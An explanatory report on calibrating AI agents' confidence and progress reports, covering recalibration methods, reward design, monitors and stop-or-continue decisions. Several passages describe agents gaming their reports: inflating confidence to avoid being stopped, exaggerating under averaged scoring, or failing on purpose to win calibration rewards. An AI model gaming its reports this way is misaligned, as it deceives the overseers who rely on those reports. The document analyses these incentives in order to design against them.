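The "Mixed" agent from the same ten runs succeeded in 50% of the runs where it reported 20%, 25% of those where it reported 70%, and 50% of those where it reported 90%. The success rate shouldn't fall as the report rises, so the method merges the six runs with reports of 20% or 70%, two of which succeeded. Reports of 20% and 70% both become 33%, and reports of 90% become 50%.

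This flexibility helps when the true curve has an odd shape. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical question answering, found that isotonic regression often reduced ECE more than Platt scaling did. But it also fits noise. On the data used for fitting, its corrected values match the success rates exactly, so its ECE there is zero even if the reports are worthless. Khan and Misri measured the difference:

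| Method, fitted separately for each group | ECE on the fitting data | ECE on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.078 |

The held-out figures depend on how the data are split. Averaged over ten random splits, they were 0.074 and 0.046, and Platt scaling still did better.

Platt scaling needed about 20 labelled questions per group to cut the original error by at least 35%, and isotonic regression needed about 80. Each agent run supplies one report at each checkpoint, so at those rates ten task types would take 200 runs with Platt scaling and 800 with isotonic regression. Agents may well need more runs, since their reports are often less informative than a classifier's outputs. Platt scaling is therefore the better default until the track record is large.

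### What a better scale does not improve

All of these corrections preserve the order of the reports, apart from ties and rare cases where a fitted slope is negative. So they can't help a supervisor decide which of two runs at the same checkpoint is in more trouble.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this on 201 customer-service runs by Gemma 4 31B, whose stated confidence was nearly always 90%, 95% or 100%. They used the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a report gave to what happened, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The raw reports scored 5.66 points worse than always stating the overall success rate. Platt scaling removed this large error, but the corrected reports scored only 0.008 points better than the success rate and AUROC barely changed, so the reports added almost no information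 beyond that rate.

Decisions based on the order of the scores don't improve either. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Platt scaling cut the ECE of an agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006. A controller used that score to decide whether to continue, hand over or quit, and the quality of its decisions didn't change.

Correcting each group separately can change how answers from different groups rank against each other, which is sometimes very useful. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. Applying a single correction to both groups raised the pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. With a correction for each group, Khan and Misri could accept 46.3% of the answers while aiming for a 10% error rate, compared with 6.9% using raw scores. But they could accept 45.4% using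 raw scores with a separate cutoff for each group, so nearly all the benefit came from treating the groups separately.

### An ECE of 0.01

The lowest expected calibration error reported for coding agents is 0.01, in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. It came from applying Platt scaling to GPT-5.2 Codex's ordinary estimates for finished patches, which had an error of 0.42 before scaling. Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the error to 0.30. Kaddour and colleagues use this comparison to argue that the prompt merely lowered GPT's estimates overall. It lowered them by 11 points for patches that passed and 12 points for patches that failed, so a correction could have the same effect without a new review.

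The paper doesn't mention testing the Platt correction on separate tasks, and it used only 100 tasks in total. If the correction was fitted and scored on the same tasks, the ECE should be near zero. Platt scaling makes the mean corrected report equal the success rate on the fitting data. With GPT's AUROC of 0.58, most corrected reports would also be close to 35% and could fall in a single bin, where the ECE would be zero by construction.

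On 100 new tasks, even a forecast equal to the true success rate would be off by about 0.04 on average from chance alone. Estimating that rate from another 100 tasks raises the expected error to about 0.05. An error of 0.01 is therefore too low to expect on new tasks, although the comparison with 0.30 probably still holds. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives a rough idea of a held-out result. It applied Platt scaling to an outside checker's scores for scientific reasoning and reports an ECE of 0.060 on a held-out half of the data.

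### Small records

Splitting the record by model, task type and checkpoint quickly leaves groups with only a handful of runs. Suppose the company has several hundred coding runs in which the agent reported about 90% at step 150, and 45% of them succeeded. Only six runs with that report were database migrations, and one of the six succeeded. Six runs are too few to justify estimating a 17% chance of success for the next migration, but an estimate of 45% would ignore what happened in those six.

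A *beta-binomial* model gives an answer in between. It treats the success rates of the different task types as draws from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The estimate for one type is then

(s + mμ) / (n + m)

where s is the number of successes in n runs, μ is the rate for all types together, and m is the number of imaginary runs by which the pooled rate counts. With m = 20, the estimate for migrations is

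(1 + 20 × 0.45) / (6 + 20) = 10/26 = 38%

The imaginary migrations affect the estimate less as real ones accumulate. The estimate is 24% after 10 successes in 60 real migrations and 18% after 100 in 600.

The right m depends on how much task types really differ. In this model, their true success rates have a variance of

μ(1 − μ) / (m + 1)

so m = 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of 11 points. If the types differ by 20 points, m is only about 5, and the six migrations pull the estimate down to 30%. A team can estimate this spread from its own record, but it has to subtract the variation that chance produces in small groups. Otherwise the types look more different than they are and the estimates shrink too little.

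*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a model of this kind for benchmark scores. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) finds such partial pooling steadier than full pooling or no pooling, especially when groups differ in size, as they nearly always do in a company's logs. Partial pooling also works for the corrections themselves. A new task type can start with the pooled values for slope and shift, then move away from them as its own runs come in.

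### A range for the share done

A team usually wants to know how far off an agent's reported progress might be. *Split conformal prediction* turns past errors into a margin without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. Kim and colleagues used it to get the margins for their search agents in SeekerGym.

The team takes one report from each of n past runs, all at the same checkpoint, and computes the error

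eᵢ = |true share − reported share|

It sorts the errors from smallest to largest and picks the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the accepted chance of a miss and the brackets mean rounding up. That error becomes the margin on either side of the next report. The reason it works is short. If the new run comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th old error is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

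Take 19 past runs with these errors, in percentage points:

1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 17, 20, 24, **30**, 41

For 90% coverage, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th error is 30 points. A report of "80% done" becomes "between 50% and 100% done", after capping the range at 100%. With fewer than nine past runs, k is larger than n and the method can't give a 90% margin.

The guarantee holds even when an agent estimates its progress poorly, but its range will be wide. Gemini 2.0 Flash's margin in SeekerGym was 74 points, so a report of 80% would become a range from 6% to 100%.

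The guarantee also holds only on average across runs. If easy and hard tasks are equally common, a 90% range could contain the true share in every easy task but only 80% of hard ones. Calculating a separate margin for each checkpoint and task type helps if each group has enough runs. A team that worries only about overstatement can rank the signed errors (reported share minus true share) and subtract the k-th from each new report. The 10% risk is then entirely that the true share is lower than the adjusted figure.

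This method doesn't suit stated confidence, which predicts either success or failure, because a 90% prediction set for an uncertain run has to contain both outcomes.

### Calibrators that use the whole run

A correction can improve the ranking if it uses more than the report. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained such a correction on whole runs. They computed 48 features from the probabilities a model gave to the words it wrote. These included how confidence changed between steps, how unstable it was within a step, its values in the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic regression turned the features into a probability of success. One version kept only the most useful features.

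In cross-validated tests, this version did better than the agent's stated confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ECE fell from 0.454 to 0.102 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71. On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so the gain was mostly in matching confidence levels to actual accuracy rather than in telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The calibrator reads a completed run and needs word probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. It would need retraining on unfinished runs to work at step 150.

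Gathering outcomes for every new kind of task takes a lot of work, so Zhang and colleagues also trained calibrators on one benchmark and applied them unchanged to another. The table compares these calibrators with ones trained on the second benchmark.

| Trained on | Applied to | ECE, transferred | ECE, direct | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
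| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Seven benchmarks together | GAIA (assistant tasks with tools) | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Transfer worked between similar tasks. In the fourth row, the transferred calibrator ranked runs as well as the direct one, but its probabilities were too far off to use. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to different patterns of reasoning in multiple-choice and open questions. Because the ranking was intact, a log-odds shift fitted to a few dozen new outcomes could correct most of the error, though they didn't try it. Moving the calibrator from SimpleQA to GPQA also made its ranking worse, which a log-odds shift can't fix.

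The last row gives results for a general calibrator on tasks unlike any in its training data. Zhang and colleagues stress that it had the lowest ECE on GAIA, but its Brier score was 0.245, compared with 0.233 for direct training and 0.25 for saying 50% every time. It is a reasonable starting point for a team that has no track record of its own, but a poor substitute for that record.

### New versions

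A model's track record can become invalid when the provider updates the model. Suppose a team had learned to subtract 20 points from Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of its own programs and kept doing so after switching to Opus 5. The team would typically have rated Opus 5's programs more than 30 points too low, because Opus 5 already underrated its own work in AgentTime.

An old correction may no longer fit even if the success rate is stable. *Continual Calibration* (2026) found that when developers fine-tune a model further, conformal ranges can start missing the truth too often before accuracy falls. Its remedy is to keep a small set of labelled examples for each task and recompute the margins after every update. A team can't expect to check only the tasks at risk, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that reliably identifies,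 across models and tests, which items an update will make worse.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends a fixed audit set that the team reruns whenever the provider, model version or settings change. For agents, the team should also rerun it when the harness changes. Fifty audit runs measure the overconfidence gap with a standard error of up to about seven points, which is precise enough to detect a reversal like the one between the two Claude models but not a shift of five points. Until the team has more runs, it can use the old record as the pooled estimate and shrink the new record toward it, with a small m.

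### A different mix of tasks

A correction can also fail when the model stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a success rate that rises from 20% to 35%, which leaves a calibrated model underconfident. If successful runs still produce the same spread of reports as before, and so do failed ones, the repair is a single shift:

b = L(0.35) − L(0.20) = −0.619 + 1.386 ≈ +0.77

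A report previously corrected to 50% should now be corrected to 68%. But the condition fails if the company starts sending the agent harder migrations and the agent still reports 90% on all of them, because the failed runs then contain more high reports than before. The company can learn how reliable those reports are only from new outcomes.

Refitting on a schedule may be safer than waiting for the measured error to rise. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of predicted ad clicks, refitting with Platt scaling every time did better than refitting only after the error had risen. That study had tens of thousands of new outcomes an hour. With twenty agent runs a week, each refit should use the old runs as well as the new ones, perhaps with less weight on the oldest, because twenty runs alone would mostly add noise.

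### Missing outcomes

Logs often leave out the runs that went worst. Raghu and colleagues started with 500 shopping runs on WebShop, but malformed output had cut off 192 of them, and another 145 reached the step limit without an outcome. A record of completed runs would cover only the remaining 163. The runs that hit the limit were three times as long as the completed ones, probably because their tasks were harder, yet the agent's mean confidence in the two groups differed by less than a point. The team could not have told from the agent's reports or the completed runs what was missing.

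If the agent is asked whether it will pass the final check within 300 steps, a run that reaches the limit or ends in malformed output should be recorded as a failure.

Runs that somebody stops on purpose are harder to handle, because nobody sees how they would have ended. Suppose a harness stops any run whose report drops below 50%. Out of 200 runs, 100 stay above that level and 60 of them succeed. The harness could let a random ten of the other 100 continue, and say three succeed. Each of the ten stands for ten runs, so the success rate without any stopping would be about

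(60 + 10 × 3) / 200 = 45%

Counting every logged outcome equally would give 63 out of 110, or 57%. If the harness let none of the low runs continue, the team could never tell whether its cutoff was stopping runs that would have succeeded. Runs that a person rescued also need their own label, because the agent didn't succeed on its own.

### Agents that know the score

Correcting reports with a track record relies on the agent continuing to report as it did before. Its reporting may change if developers train the model on its scores, or if the instructions tell it the consequences of its reports. For example, an agent whose run will be stopped if it reports less than 70% has a reason to report 71%.

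Some scoring rules meant to reward accuracy also reward exaggeration. Raghu and colleagues prove this for the common practice of averaging an agent's reports over a run and computing one Brier score from the average. Suppose an agent reported a 50% chance of success at its first checkpoint and now believes the chance is 80%. An honest second report makes the average 65%. A report of 100% makes it 75%, which is closer to 80% and so earns a better expected score. Scoring each report separately with the Brier or log score, then adding the results with weights chosen in advance, removes the incentive to exaggerate.

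A correction can also be applied twice. If the agent is given its own record and lowers its reports by 20 points, a harness that still applies the old correction will lower them again. Whenever the information the agent has about its record changes, the team has to start a new set of entries, as it would for a new model version.

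## Getting more accurate reports from the agent itself

Recalibration changes the numbers in reports but not their order, so ranking runs more accurately requires reports that contain more information. Researchers have tried to add this information by showing models their past results, changing the prompt, and training models on how their runs ended. Each approach has reduced overconfidence in some models, but there is little evidence that any of them helps an agent notice that its current run is failing.

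### Showing a model its past results

In one experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan and colleagues had each model act as a software contractor and offered it nine short Python tasks, one after another. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each task, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined, with its earlier decisions, code and results still in its context.

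Half the contracts were for tasks that every model in the original test had solved, and the other half were for tasks that all of them had failed. Each model went through all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so it couldn't tell from earlier results alone whether the next task was solvable. Accepting every contract would have earned nothing on average, as would declining every contract. A perfect forecaster would have earned 50 cents per contract.

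The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more selective and earned much more as they gained experience. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the contracts. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model stayed overconfident. On the ninth contract, mean stated confidence was still above 50%, although only half the tasks were solvable.

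The higher profits came mostly from accepting fewer contracts, since AUROC improved only slightly in most models and fell in some of the smaller ones. The expected profit per contract is

profit = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted) − ½ × (share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

Suppose a model accepts 98% of the solvable contracts and 85% of the unsolvable ones, for a profit of 6.5 cents. A higher cutoff might lower those rates to 70% and 30% and raise the profit to 20 cents, even though the model still ranks the contracts the same way and is no better at telling which ones are solvable.

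The models' decisions also improved more than their stated probabilities did. To maximise profit, a model should accept any contract it gives more than a 50% chance of success. The models used a fairly consistent cutoff above 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. A model that treated its own estimates as too high would make the same choices, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a team may learn something from asking an agent both for a percentage and whether it would accept a bet on its run succeeding.

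The instructions may have contributed to the improvement. They described a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence, and each new offer followed a reminder to reflect on past results. No group saw its results without this guidance, so a plain list of past results might have less effect. The models also wrote single pieces of code with their reasoning phase switched off, rather than carrying out long agent runs.

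A few dozen long runs would not fit in a model's context, so a team would have to store a summary of each. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a bank of these summaries, each with five fields: the task, the model's reflection on its work before it knew the result, its stated confidence, the outcome, and a lesson the model writes afterwards. One lesson, from a failed mathematical proof, is to state lower confidence when an argument depends on an unchecked assumption of symmetry. The model never sees a lesson while reflecting on ungraded work, because knowing outcomes can bias its judgment. In the database migration, the lesson might be to check every fingerprint before deleting the source.

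### Asking a reviewer to look for bugs

Changing the prompt is easier and needs no past results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, by Kaddour and colleagues, compares an ordinary prompt for reviewing finished patches with one that tells the reviewer to search for edge cases, failure modes and gaps before giving a probability. The table shows how the estimates changed.

| Model | Mean estimate | ECE | Fall for patches that passed | Fall for patches that failed | AUROC |
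|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% → 61% | 0.42 → 0.30 | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% → 62% | 0.66 → 0.53 | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% → 47% | 0.37 → 0.24 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 → 0.64 |

ECE improved in all three models, but GPT's improvement came only from the uniform fall in its estimates described earlier, which Platt scaling can match. A prompt that lowers estimates for bad patches more than for good ones adds information that recalibration can't supply. The figures for Gemini and Claude suggest this kind of improvement.

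One failed patch shows how searching for bugs can add information. It was meant to make a new identifier available in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of succeeding. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, found that another function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

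The evidence for this improvement is weak, however. Only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Claude's passed. If the prompt lowered confidence in good and bad patches equally, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time for Gemini and 9% for Claude. The 95% intervals for Claude's AUROC also overlap heavily, at 0.42 to 0.67 with the ordinary prompt and 0.51 to 0.76 with the bug-finding one.

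The new estimates were still 20 to 40 points too high on average. Their Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Predicting each model's overall success rate for every patch would have given better scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

A bug-finding review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one, because the reviewer took nearly twice as many steps. For a team with a track record, the extra 29 cents is worth paying only if the bug-finding estimates still predict outcomes better after the team corrects both kinds of review. For GPT, taking the lower of the estimates from before and after the run did almost as well on ECE, bringing it to 0.32.

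### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training could in principle teach an agent to recognise signs of failure that a prompt doesn't mention. Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent to do this in ALFWorld, the household simulator. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole run would succeed. The run's outcome was then used as the correct answer for every report.

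If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the reward for a report is

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

This is one minus the Brier score for that report. In a failed run, a report of 20% earns 0.96 and a report of 80% earns 0.36. To see which report earns the most on average, suppose the true chance of success at that step is p. The expected reward is

p × [1 − (c − 1)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

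The agent's report affects only the last term, which penalizes any gap between c and p, so the expected reward is highest when c = p. If the true chance is 20%, an honest report of 20% earns 0.84 on average, a report of 50% earns 0.75 and a report of 90% earns 0.35.

With this reward alone, an agent could do well by failing on purpose, because a run that is certain to fail earns the full reward of 1 if every report is 0%. Hathidara therefore adds a separate reward for success. With both rewards, an honest agent whose chance of success is p expects a total of 1 + p², so it always gains by raising p.

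*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the choice of score matters in RLCR, an earlier method by Damani and colleagues that combines a reward for a correct answer with a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If the penalty were the log score, a model with a 50% chance of being right would expect to gain 0.5 for correctness and lose 0.69 to the penalty, for a total of −0.19. It would do better to deliberately give a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores 0. With the Brier penalty, an honest attempt averages 0.25.

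The training method, called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the agent attempt each task six times and compares each step's rewards with the average for those six attempts. It then makes the choices that did better than average more likely. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such methods can learn only from confidence values that the model produces during training. If a model almost always reports 99%, as Gemini 3 Pro did before its coding runs, it will rarely produce a low number for the training to reward.

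### What the trained agent learned

Hathidara compared four versions of the reward with a control trained only to write its confidence in the right format. The table shows results on 128 new ALFWorld tasks for the untrained agent, the control and two of the four versions. One adds a small bonus for reports near 50%, and the other for reports far from the average of the six attempts.

| | Untrained | Format only | Brier, bonus near 50% | Brier, bonus for spread |
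|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.1% | 18.8% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Mean confidence, first three steps | 48% | 48% | 19% | 11% |
| ECE, first three steps | 0.277 | 0.290 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.115 | 0.054 |
| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.790 |
| Between-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.862 | 0.897 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.661 |
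| Pooled AUROC, first step only | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642 | 0.700 |

Across all four versions, ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, with no clear loss in task success. Much of the improvement came from learning that most runs fail. Mean confidence over all steps dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 6% of steps belonged to successful runs. An agent that always reported 6% would have had an ECE near zero.

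The bonuses may account for part of the remaining error, because they move the best report away from the true chance. With the bonus for reports near 50%, the expected reward is highest at

c = (p + 0.2) / 1.4

so an agent that is certain to fail should report 14%. Both versions with this bonus had an ECE of about 0.115 over all steps, twice that of the versions with a bonus for spread. In the first three steps the order reversed, because the spread versions had become too pessimistic: they reported about 10% on average when about 20% of runs succeeded. A team that reads reports early in a run would therefore choose a different version from one that looks only at the ECE over all steps. Hathidara didn't train a live agent on the Brier reward without a bonus.

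The ranking of runs improved too. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But the gain came from telling tasks apart, and AUROC within a task did not reliably improve over the untrained agent. The within-task comparison could use only 15 to 20 tasks per version, but no version met the criterion for success that Hathidara had set in advance.

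The agent mainly learned to recognise difficult tasks sooner. Before training, its first report was almost always 50%, and its confidence began to distinguish easier tasks from harder ones only after it saw the result of an action. After training, its first report already distinguished them somewhat. This fits the training method, because when all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step, including the first. By itself, the earlier distinction didn't help a supervisor choose tasks. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest average early confidence, it would succeed on 36% of them without training and 35–36% with it.

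In the migration, such training might teach the agent to start with 45% instead of 90%, but not necessarily to lower that number at step 40, when the copying script cuts off the delivery notes.

Other experiments don't settle whether the method can teach this. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07 but stayed close to 0.5, the score for random guessing. A control trained only on the format did at least as well. With a 14-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, pooled AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, an increase small enough to be chance. In live runs on WebShop, the agent succeeded less than 2% of the time, too rarely to measure the effect.

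Training can also make an agent's word probabilities a less reliable warning of failure. In a separate experiment on recorded runs, Hathidara measured how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words, where a more even spread suggests more uncertainty. Before training, this measure predicted failure better than stated confidence did in all three environments. After training, it was worse than chance in TextWorld and WebShop, with AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43. A team that uses word probabilities as an independent check needs to retest them after training the agent.

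### Learning from hindsight

Reported progress is harder to train because most tasks have no correct percentage for each step. In a pilot, Ma and colleagues found that examples with hindsight labels helped more than just asking the agent to report its progress. Their training method, RePro (retrospective progress-aware training), therefore has the agent produce its own labels. The agent estimates its progress before each action. After the run, it sees the full record and the outcome, then re-estimates its progress at each step.

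Training starts with a small set of successful runs that another model, DeepSeek-V4, has labelled in hindsight. The agent then practises on new tasks, with rewards for:

- completing the task
- raising its progress from one step to the next, as judged in hindsight
- giving live estimates that are close to its hindsight estimates and that rise and fall with them
- starting near 0% and ending successful runs near 100%

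None of these rewards compares a progress estimate with the state of the environment. If the agent misunderstands the task in the same way during and after the run, its two sets of estimates can agree and still be wrong. In one WebShop run, an agent mistook a Henley T-shirt for the dress shirt it was supposed to buy, put its progress at 100%, and bought the T-shirt.

RePro made agents more successful. The table compares them with agents that reported progress and trained on task success, but without the hindsight examples or hindsight rewards. The figures are averages over several checkpoints late in training.

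| Environment | Model size | Without hindsight | RePro |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1.5 billion | 67.2% | 76.1% |
| WebShop | 3 billion | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| WebShop | 7 billion | 74.7% | 80.5% |
| ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 78.5% | 96.0% |
| ALFWorld | 7 billion | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 4 billion | 74.1% | 81.6% |

The labelled examples explain some of this. Agents trained first on these examples and then only on task success reached 75–80% on WebShop at their best checkpoints, compared with 82–84% for the full method, so the hindsight rewards seem to add about five to seven points.

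It is unknown whether RePro makes live progress reports more accurate. Ma and colleagues measured how much higher the agent's progress estimates were in successful runs than in failed ones, averaged over the steps. The difference was at most 2 points for agents without hindsight training, and 6, 32 and 19 points for RePro's three model sizes, from smallest to largest. But the RePro agents made these estimates in hindsight, when they already knew the outcome, so a large difference would be likely even if training had taught them nothing about judging a run in progress.

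A fair comparison would use the live estimates from both groups. RePro agents produce these at every step, so the comparison needs no new training. Researchers could also count completed requirements, such as the right product, size and colour, to see whether a reported "50%" is close to the share actually completed.

### From short simulations to long tasks

Both training studies used small models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in simple simulations that ran for at most 50 steps. Nobody has shown that either method works for a frontier model on a task of several hundred steps, or that the improvement carries over to another kind of work or a different harness.

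Long tasks also make the training take much longer. Hathidara's live training used 120 rounds of four tasks with six attempts each, or 2,880 runs. Those runs took about eight hours on one graphics processor in ALFWorld. At four hours per migration, the same number of runs would take 11,520 hours of agent time.

A team could make each run more informative by using the saved checkpoints and planted faults described earlier. It would restart the migration several times from the same midpoint, with some orders permanently missing in half of the copies. Every attempt would have the same task and step number, so the agent could earn a high reward for accurate confidence only by noticing the missing orders. This would train the ability that didn't clearly improve in ALFWorld, but neither study tried it.

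## Using reports to continue, stop, restart or call a person

A report is accurate enough to act on if it leads to better decisions than the success rate alone would. That depends on the value of success, failure and further work, so an inflated report of 90% can be harmless in one task but lead to a bad decision in another.

### The decision rule

Let p be the corrected chance of success, V the value of a success and c the cost of finishing the run. If stopping has no value of its own, the harness should let the agent continue while

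pV > c

Money already spent shouldn't affect the decision to continue. Suppose the database migration is worth $400 to the company and the second half of the run costs $30. At step 150, the agent reports a 90% chance of success, which correction lowers to 45%. Continuing then has an expected value of 0.45 × $400 = $180, more than the $30 cost. The company should continue whenever the chance of success is above 30/400 = 7.5%. Both estimates are above that, so the inflated report does no harm here.

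An undetected failure changes the calculation. Suppose the company checks only a sample of orders at the end, which misses a share u of failed migrations, and each missed failure costs L. The rule becomes

pV − (1 − p)uL > c

With u = 20% and L = $2,000, the left side is 180 − 220 = −$40, so the harness should stop the run. With the uncorrected 90%, it would be 360 − 40 = $320, and the harness would continue. The possible loss raises the break-even chance from 7.5% to 54%. Checking every order would remove the expected loss of $220 and make continuing worth $150 after other costs, so the company should be willing to pay up to $150 for the full check.

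If the company can try again, stopping is worth as much as a new attempt. Suppose a new run costs $60 and succeeds 40% of the time, so its expected value W is 0.4 × 400 − 60 = $100. The company can restart now, or finish the current run and restart only if it fails. Finishing first is better when

p(V − W) > c

which here means any chance above 10%. This assumes that the final check catches every failure, that a failed run does no lasting damage and that there is time for both attempts. Under those conditions, a harness should rarely interrupt a run just to start again.

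### What low confidence is worth

In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues measured how well a simple cutoff on stated confidence picks out failing web research runs. Precision is the share of flagged runs that fail, and recall is the share of failing runs that the cutoff flags. The last two columns convert the average precision and recall into approximate counts for 100 runs, of which 62 fail.

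| Flag confidence below | When | Precision | Recall | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Midpoint | 0.68 | 0.62 | 38 of 62 | 18 of 38 |
| 90% | Midpoint | 0.64 | 0.96 | 60 of 62 | 33 of 38 |
| 80% | End | 0.95 | 0.46 | 29 of 62 | 1 or 2 of 38 |
| 90% | End | 0.88 | 0.76 | 47 of 62 | 6 of 38 |

At the midpoint, the 80% cutoff is barely better than chance. A random selection of 56 runs would include about 35 that fail and 21 that succeed.

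Under the decision rule, this signal doesn't justify stopping a run. About 32% of the runs flagged at the midpoint succeed if they continue. If the second half costs as much as the first, continuing is worthwhile if a success is worth more than 0.5/0.32 = 1.6 times the cost of a whole run. But only 38% of all runs succeed, so the task was worth starting only if a success is worth at least 1/0.38 = 2.6 times that cost. If the task was worth starting, a flagged run is therefore worth continuing, unless failures do harm beyond the cost of the run. Asking about the final outcome instead of the current step might give a better signal.

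A declaration that the task is impossible may be more useful than a low percentage. In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at the first such declaration would save 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points, depending on the model. These savings are surprisingly large, given that the models recognised most failures only near the end. One explanation is that a single early "impossible" ends the run, even if the model would have reversed that assessment a turn later.

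### What a separate monitor has to save

Instead of relying on the agent's report, a harness can ask another model to predict failure. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, work out when this reduces the cost per successful run. Let g be the share of running costs that early stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. The cost per success changes by a factor of

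(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

so the monitor pays for itself only if g > m + r.

Claude Opus 5 was the best monitor in the study at ranking coding runs, with an AUROC of 0.75 on SWE-bench Verified. It saved 16% of the running costs by stopping runs early, but its own calls added 45% and it stopped 4% of the runs that would have succeeded, so the cost per success rose by 35%. A group of five small models, trained on past runs and their outcomes, ranked GPT-5.6 Luna's runs less well but cost almost nothing. It lowered the cost per success by 4.5% and kept 99% of the successes.

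Stopping runs early can lower the cost per success and still not be worthwhile, because it can also reduce the number of successes. On SWE-bench Pro, the same small monitor cut the cost per success by 24%, but it stopped about 40 runs that would have succeeded and only 30 that would have failed. Total spending fell by roughly 45% and the number of successes by 28%. Using the monitor is therefore a gain only if a success is worth less than about 1.6 times what it costs without the monitor. Liang and colleagues had set the cutoff on other tasks to stop at most 5% of successful runs, so a team needs to check its cutoff on the work it will actually monitor.

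### Interrupting a run or restarting it

A harness can also make the agent pause and reconsider. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called AUQ. The agent states its confidence and its doubts before each action. If its confidence is below a cutoff, the agent generates three alternatives that address those doubts, and the harness chooses among them by confidence and agreement. If the result is still uncertain, the agent tries again with its full history in view.

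In the ALFWorld household tasks, AUQ raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3%. The paper reports that AUQ corrected 14.3% of failures and turned 3.6% of successes into failures, but these figures match the 10.7-point gain only if they are percentages of all tasks. Reflection also tended to raise confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, so a harness shouldn't treat a rise in confidence as proof that the agent has fixed the problem.

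Whether an interruption helps depends on how often it rescues a failing run and how often it derails a good one. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express this with the failure rate without interruptions, f, the share of failing tasks rescued, r, and the share of successful tasks derailed, d:

change in success rate = f × r − (1 − f) × d

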